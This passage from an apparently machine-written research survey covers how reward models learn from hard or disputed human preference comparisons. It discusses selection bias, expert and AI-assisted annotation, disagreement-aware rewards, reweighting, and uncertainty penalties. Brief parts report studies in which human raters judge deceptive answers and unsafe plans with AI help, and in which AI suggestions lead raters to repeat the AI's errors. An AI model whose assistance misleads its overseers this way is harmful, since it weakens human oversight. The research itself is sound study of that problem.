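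Another experiment supports asking about close comparisons. With the Equal teacher and a budget of 2,000 questions on the four-legged robot, learners that asked about the pairs they were most uncertain of received more ties than learners that chose at random, but still ended up with better behaviour. B-Pref's simulated teachers don't model comparisons that are hard because something is hidden or because two values conflict, so its results don't apply to those comparisons.

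### From easy tasks to hard ones

Leaving out hard comparisons would do less harm if models could learn from easy cases how to handle hard ones. Two studies from 2024 gave some evidence that they can. Peter Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that reward models could apply what they learned from easy problems to hard ones, even where ordinary fine-tuned language models might not.

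In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) argue that such studies may have overestimated the effect, partly because the studies used only two or three difficulty levels. They tested six sets of questions on subjects such as science, mathematics and reasoning, and estimated each question's difficulty from the past results of more than 4,000 language models. Their estimation method, which comes from educational testing, uses the Bradley–Terry formula with the model's ability minus the question's difficulty in place of the reward gap.

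They divided each set into ten equal levels, trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Transfer was weak in both directions. It was best between neighbouring levels and weakened with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained on the easiest level improved on nearby levels but did much worse from about the middle of the range upwards. On one set of mathematics problems, transfer was moderate for Qwen models but mostly absent for Llama models.

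Some of these results may come from small training sets, since a tenth of the smallest set is only about 76 questions. The training method seems to matter too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on simple planning problems and tested them on more complex ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the complex problems, and a form of reinforcement learning transferred best.

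Kordi and colleagues also checked whether questions that are hard for models are hard for people, and found that mostly they are not. The strongest correlation between their difficulty scores for models and any human-based measure was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation with answer length was −0.28. A study that leaves out questions that are hard for models therefore provides little evidence about the effect of leaving out questions that are hard for annotators.

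Other experiments suggest that a small share of hard examples can provide most of the benefit. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) trained translation models on equal amounts of data with different shares of hard sentences. The models translated specialist terms correctly 78.7% of the time when trained on no hard sentences and 89.9% when trained only on hard ones. Training on data with a quarter hard sentences achieved 71% of that gain. However, these sentences had reference translations, whereas a hard comparison may have no reliable answer.

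The quality of the feedback can determine whether leaving out hard examples helps or hurts. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training on problems whose answers are easy to verify with training on problems whose answers are hard to verify. When a rule-based program graded the answers, models scored 39.6% after training on the easy-to-verify problems and 35.7% after the hard ones, because the program graded the hard ones less accurately. When a language model did the grading, the hard problems gave the better result, 43.4% against 41.2%. By analogy, hard comparisons may be worth keeping only if someone can judge them well.

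Normative questions are a particular concern because they may have no answer to check. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods for getting truthful answers from models on tasks beyond human ability, including methods that train on easy tasks. The methods were often overconfident on normative questions, and prominent features unrelated to truth misled them. The paper suggests that idealised datasets made earlier results look better than they should have.

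### The experiment that would settle the question

An experiment to test for this selection bias would start with comparisons that many people have judged. Researchers would sort the hard ones by why they are hard and hold some of them out for testing. They would then train one group of reward models on all the remaining comparisons, a second on only the easy ones, and a third on a random subset the same size as the easy set. Each group would contain several models trained with different random seeds. Every model would then score the held-out comparisons.

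If leaving out hard comparisons makes the reward underdetermined, reward gaps on those comparisons should vary more among models trained only on easy comparisons than among models trained on the random subset. If hard comparisons mostly add noise, the models trained without them should be at least as consistent and accurate as those trained on the random subset.

Collecting the test answers would be the most expensive part. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called one response "much better" chose the same side three days later 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". If all the slight preferences were equally uncertain, a single answer would match the side the person usually favours only about 71% of the time, so a fair test would need repeated answers. Pairs with a hidden error would need an expert or a reference solution, and for conflicts of value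 the model would have to be tested against the share of people who prefer each response. Even with perfect answers, detecting a 5-point difference when accuracy is around 60% would take about 1,500 hard comparisons, or somewhat fewer if every model scores the same ones.

Nobody appears to have trained a reward model without the comparisons humans find hard and then tested it on them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar removed one kind of comparison from training and tested on it, but they used synthetic labels, so human difficulty played no part. *CharacterFlywheel* comes closest among studies with human annotators. Its researchers already have three judgments for each pair, so they could report how their reward models score the disputed pairs without collecting new data.

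## Ways to learn from hard comparisons

A developer could require annotators to answer every comparison. The usual objection is that this only replaces missing data with wrong data, and in simulated robot tasks wrong answers did more damage than skips. Whether the objection holds depends on why the comparison is hard.

When two responses are close in quality, forcing annotators to choose gives noisy but usable data. The repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that a single choice matches the side a person usually favours about 71% of the time. At that rate, the majority of five independent choices would match it 85% of the time. Forced choices are less useful when one of two proofs has a hidden flaw and most annotators miss it. If only 40% of annotators prefer the valid proof, the majority of five would pick it 32% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse. Forcing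 a choice then fills the gap in the data with wrong labels, and collecting more choices only makes those labels look more certain.

If the request is unclear or people want different things, people forced to choose may all answer sincerely, but a single label doesn't show why their answers differ. A developer therefore has to know why a comparison is hard before choosing a remedy.

### Telling people what to look for

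Some comparisons are hard only because people overlook something that matters. Merker and colleagues sort the features of a task, based on a user's demonstrations, into those the user attended to, those the user neglected and those that are irrelevant. In the coffee mug example, the demonstrations show how far to stay from a laptop but not from a person. The robot keeps its estimate for the laptop, assumes that an apple on the table doesn't matter, and treats the weight on distance to the person as unknown.

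It then picks comparisons by information gain as usual. Most of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected feature, so it tends to offer movements that differ in that feature. Before each question, it tells the user which feature to focus on, and it treats the answer as evidence about that feature alone.

In simulations with a robot arm, the revised starting belief raised the reward of the chosen movements by an average of 13.0% over standard active learning after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, in a task where the robot carried a utensil past a stove and a person. The simulated user had neglected the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

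Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks, with and without the revised belief and with and without the explanations. Each change improved the learned reward, and the two together improved it more. Participants also found questions with explanations easier to answer. However, the robot in this study was given the underspecified features, so the study did not test the diagnosis. In the simulations, a wrong diagnosis made the robot discard good evidence and start from a worse position.

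Another drawback of the explanations is that a user who thinks only about distance to the person doesn't reveal how much speed, or anything else, they would trade for it. When only one feature was neglected, simulated robots that gave explanations improved at first and then got worse. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. Explanations are therefore better suited to comparisons where a difference is hard to notice than to those where values conflict. Merker and colleagues suggest drawing the user's attention to more features as the robot learns, but they have not tested this.

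People can also misread what a question is about. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative comparison may include a movement that fails to stack the dishes, which makes the user think the robot still doesn't know where to stack them. Their robot asks less informative questions that also show the user what it has learned. In their studies, it learned as quickly as standard methods, and users had a better idea of what it knew.

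### Hiring specialists

Developers can hire experts to judge answers that other annotators can't check. NVIDIA did this for HelpSteer3-Preference, where annotators could search the internet but not consult a language model. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about 10 points above the best earlier result they found. But the dataset was also more than four times as large as its predecessor and covered more subjects, so we can't credit the gain to expertise alone.

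Training specialists can cost more than annotation. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), new annotators needed six weeks to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on exams. This training was the project's largest cost and the main reason the first release stopped at about 4,000 videos.

Specialists help catch hidden errors, but they can't settle questions of taste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even trained annotators following a structured procedure found some pairs they couldn't judge confidently, because the choice was ambiguous or subjective. Jha compared judgments by the creators of MT-Bench, a chatbot test, with those of experts recruited to judge the same answers. On 246 comparisons where the members of each group agreed with one another, the two groups preferred opposite answers 8.5% of the time.

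### AI help with checking

AI assistance is cheaper than training specialists and could let ordinary annotators check more. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from an AI model's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI verdict on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. When the raters could also see the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

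Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the quotations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. After several rounds of practice, the raters had become more accurate on their own. By then the quotations no longer helped, and the fullest version of the assistance made them less accurate.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was unsure. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. Splitting each question into smaller ones raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve deception detection. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about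 whether the assistant was behaving deceptively.

The largest and most recent study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% when they saw three candidate answers, and 64.5% when the AI split the task up and filled in most of the parts. Although these averages are close, help greatly changed which questions the raters got right.

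| Form of help | Change in accuracy where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | +8.0 points | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Two likely answers with explanations | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (not significant) |
| Three candidate answers with reasons | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Subtasks, mostly with suggested answers | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

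The top two rows cover only questions on which the AI was unsure, while the bottom two cover all questions. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change. Still, the third row shows a drop from 36.7% to 20.6% in how often raters corrected the AI's errors. This is serious for reward learning because the labels would repeat the AI's mistakes, and the reward model would learn them as human preferences. On this evidence, showing people sources is safer than showing them answers.

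### Rewards that represent disagreement

If people disagree because they want different things, neither expertise nor assistance will produce one right label. A reward model can instead predict how opinions vary. Zhang and colleagues give each answer a mean reward and a standard deviation across people. They assume that a person calls two answers tied if the rewards differ by less than 0.5, slightly prefers one if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and significantly prefers one if they differ by more. They then train the model so that its predicted shares of these judgments match the annotators' shares.

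This separates two cases that are indistinguishable under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose two answers have the same mean reward and their rewards vary independently. If each reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, about 92% of people should call a tie. If the standard deviation is 1.5, only 19% should, while 24% should significantly prefer the first answer and another 24% the second.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their models could identify disputed comparisons. They used AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen disputed comparison as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing would give 50%. For ordinary reward models, they treated a smaller reward gap as the sign of a dispute.

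| Reward model | Spotting disputes: MultiPref / HelpSteer2 | Predicting preferences: MultiPref / HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one combined label | 45.8% / 48.2% | 66.3% / 68.3% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 61.5% / 58.2% | 66.4% / 68.4% |
| Predicted shares of five ratings | Not tested / 64.8% | Not tested / 65.9% |

The best model on each dataset improved on the ordinary one by about 16 points. The model with a mean and standard deviation improved without losing accuracy in predicting preferences. However, the improvement required several annotators per comparison, which many datasets lack. Even the best model ranked the pair wrongly about a third of the time.

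How a developer uses the prediction matters as much as its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark that AI judges score. Of the 50 requests the model rated most divisive, 21 had answers that split between complying and refusing, and 8 were unclear. They recommend removing such requests from general benchmarks. They also mention removing them from training as one option, but that would bring back the gap the model was built to detect.

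### Margins that depend on agreement

A cheaper approach keeps a single reward per answer and changes how large a gap training demands. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model vote ten times on each training pair. If v votes go to one answer, the margin is

m = |v − 5| / 5

so it is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for 8 to 2 and 0 for an even split. The training penalty becomes

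log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)))

On a unanimous pair, a reward gap of 1 now carries a penalty of 0.69, the same as equal scores on an evenly split pair. Training therefore pushes scores further apart on pairs that people agree on. It does not pull scores together on disputed pairs, because a margin of 0 leaves the ordinary penalty in place, and that penalty still raises the recorded winner's score relative to the loser's.

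To test the method, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs where the request had several good answers, the correlation between the reward model and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. It hardly changed on requests with one correct answer. The method needs no new human labels, but the votes reflect a language model's estimate of human disagreement, and the test set was small.

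Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the strength of preference that human annotators recorded, and add a scale q for each request. Training works with the quantity

(reward gap − margin) / q

where q lies between 0.5 and 2. Suppose the margin is 2 and the current gap is 1. Training then pulls the two answers apart nearly six times as strongly when q is 0.5 as when it is 2. Doubtful requests stay in the data but count for less.

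With an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method beat ordinary direct preference optimisation in 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons on two sets of requests, as judged by a reward model. The method also normalises for answer length, so these figures don't isolate the effect of q. Estimating q requires training five auxiliary models, each with a fifth of the requests left out, and comparing their reward gaps with the margins.

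Like Gao and colleagues' validation loss, q tends to be high where models trained on other requests fail to predict the recorded preference. Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that it measures annotators' doubt. It could therefore also give less weight to rare conflicts of value, though it wouldn't delete them.

### Correcting the sample

If hard comparisons are scarce in the data but not absent, a developer can give them more weight. The standard method divides each answer's training penalty by the probability that the answer would enter the data. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) used such weights to correct the sampling bias of active learners. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that when a learner picks questions at random with probabilities it has set itself, the bias in its sample is known exactly.

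Suppose a pool has 1,000 comparisons. In 900 of them, one answer is both safer and more helpful, and in the other 100 the safer answer is less helpful. Annotators answer all 900, but only a random 10 of the 100 conflict pairs. Weighting each of those 10 answers by 10 restores the original balance but not the lost precision, because there are still only 10 answers and one careless choice now counts ten times. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that large weights of this kind can dominate an estimate.

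If the annotation guidelines exclude every conflict pair, the chance that an annotator answers one is zero. Its weight would be 1/0, and there is no answer to weight. Reweighting the other 900 comparisons doesn't help either, because a pair in which one response is both safer and more helpful fits any trade-off between safety and helpfulness, whatever its weight.

A random reserve prevents this. An active learner that can ask 1,000 questions might choose 900 by its usual rule and draw 100 at random from a pool of 10,000, giving every comparison at least a 1% chance of being asked. Giving up active selection for those 100 questions probably does little harm, since *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* found no advantage for active selection with real crowd labels. But if 5% of the pool is hard, the reserve will contain only about five hard comparisons.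 A better design would sample comparisons that are likely to be hard at a higher, known rate, then give them proportionally less weight.

Annotators may skip some of the comparisons they are given, so developers also need to record skips. If annotators picked a reason from a short menu, developers would know what to do with each skipped comparison. They could send "about equal" to a model that allows for ties, "cannot check" to a specialist, "unclear request" back for rewriting, and "depends on values" to a larger group of annotators. Picking a reason would take a few seconds per skip, but nobody appears to have measured how much this improves a reward model.

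Recorded skips also let a developer estimate the chance that an annotator answers and weight the answers accordingly, but this works only if that chance doesn't depend on which answer the annotator would give. In the earlier example of two proofs, half of the 60 annotators who preferred the valid one skipped, and all 40 who preferred the flawed one answered. Giving every answer the same weight based on the overall response rate leaves the misleading split of 30 to 40 unchanged. The right weights are 2 for the valid proof and 1 for the flawed one, but the developer can't calculate them from the data because the people who skipped never said which proof they preferred. The developer would have to ask some of those people again or consult an expert.

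In practice, such corrections are often incomplete. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measured this using the full data. Keeping only the tasks that language models answered correctly raised their score for faithfully following their written reasoning from 50.7% to about 58%. Reweighting by the number of steps in each task removed between 23% and 34% of that increase, depending on how the researchers estimated the chances of a correct answer. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes setting suitable probabilities for reweighting as a major challenge for recommender systems.

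The problem also affects developers who learn from users' actions, such as copying an answer, instead of asking users to compare answers. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that some answers are more likely than others to prompt any action, and that a user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it.

Reweighting comparisons to correct for selection bias matters mainly when the model is too simple to fit every comparison, because the mix of comparisons then determines which errors it makes. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that the bias from active selection harms simple models such as linear regression but can help neural networks. A robot that learns only four feature weights may therefore need the correction more than a large reward model does.

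### Acting on an uncertain reward

A pessimistic learner can limit the harm from the gaps that remain by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated reward. Suppose one option has an estimated reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and another has 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a penalty of half a standard deviation, the scores become 1.25 and 1.45, so the learner picks the second option. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* proves, for a mathematical model of uncertain rewards, that training with this kind of penalty reduces risk.

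The penalty depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to output an interval as well as a score, and calibrates the intervals so that they should contain the true value a stated share of the time. Guarantees like this normally hold on average over cases similar to the calibration data. If the calibration data also lack hard comparisons, the intervals for hard cases may be too narrow. The penalty will also make the system favour whatever the data cover well, even when people would have preferred something else.

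Another option is to send uncertain cases to a stronger judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, sent only the pairs their reward model was unsure about to a slower, stronger AI judge. This worked significantly better than sending the same number of random pairs. It can help with errors the stronger judge can detect, but it doesn't resolve whose preferences should count. Jha found that three AI judges agreed with crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with experts.

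Passing cases to people is harder to get right. In Shi and colleagues' study, a perfect rule for choosing between the human and AI answers would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for the AI alone to 78.0%. The 260 set-ups they tested, each using its best rule, averaged 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The AI's confidence was not a good enough guide to which cases people would have gotten right.

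When the uncertainty is about what a particular user wants, the system can ask that user. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that a model proposing a new route for network traffic explain the trade-off and ask for confirmation if it doesn't know whether the operator would approve. The system can decide whether to ask by comparing the expected loss from guessing with the loss from interrupting the user. Suppose a robot considers two paths equally likely to be the one its user wants, a wrong choice would lose 4 units of reward, and an interruption would lose 1. Guessing loses 2 on average, so the robot should ask. If a wrong choice would reduce the reward by only 0.1, as it might when choosing between speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, the robot should pick one without asking.

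Current evaluation methods may discourage systems from asking for clarification. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to unclear requests, those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Using such scores as a training reward would teach a system not to ask.
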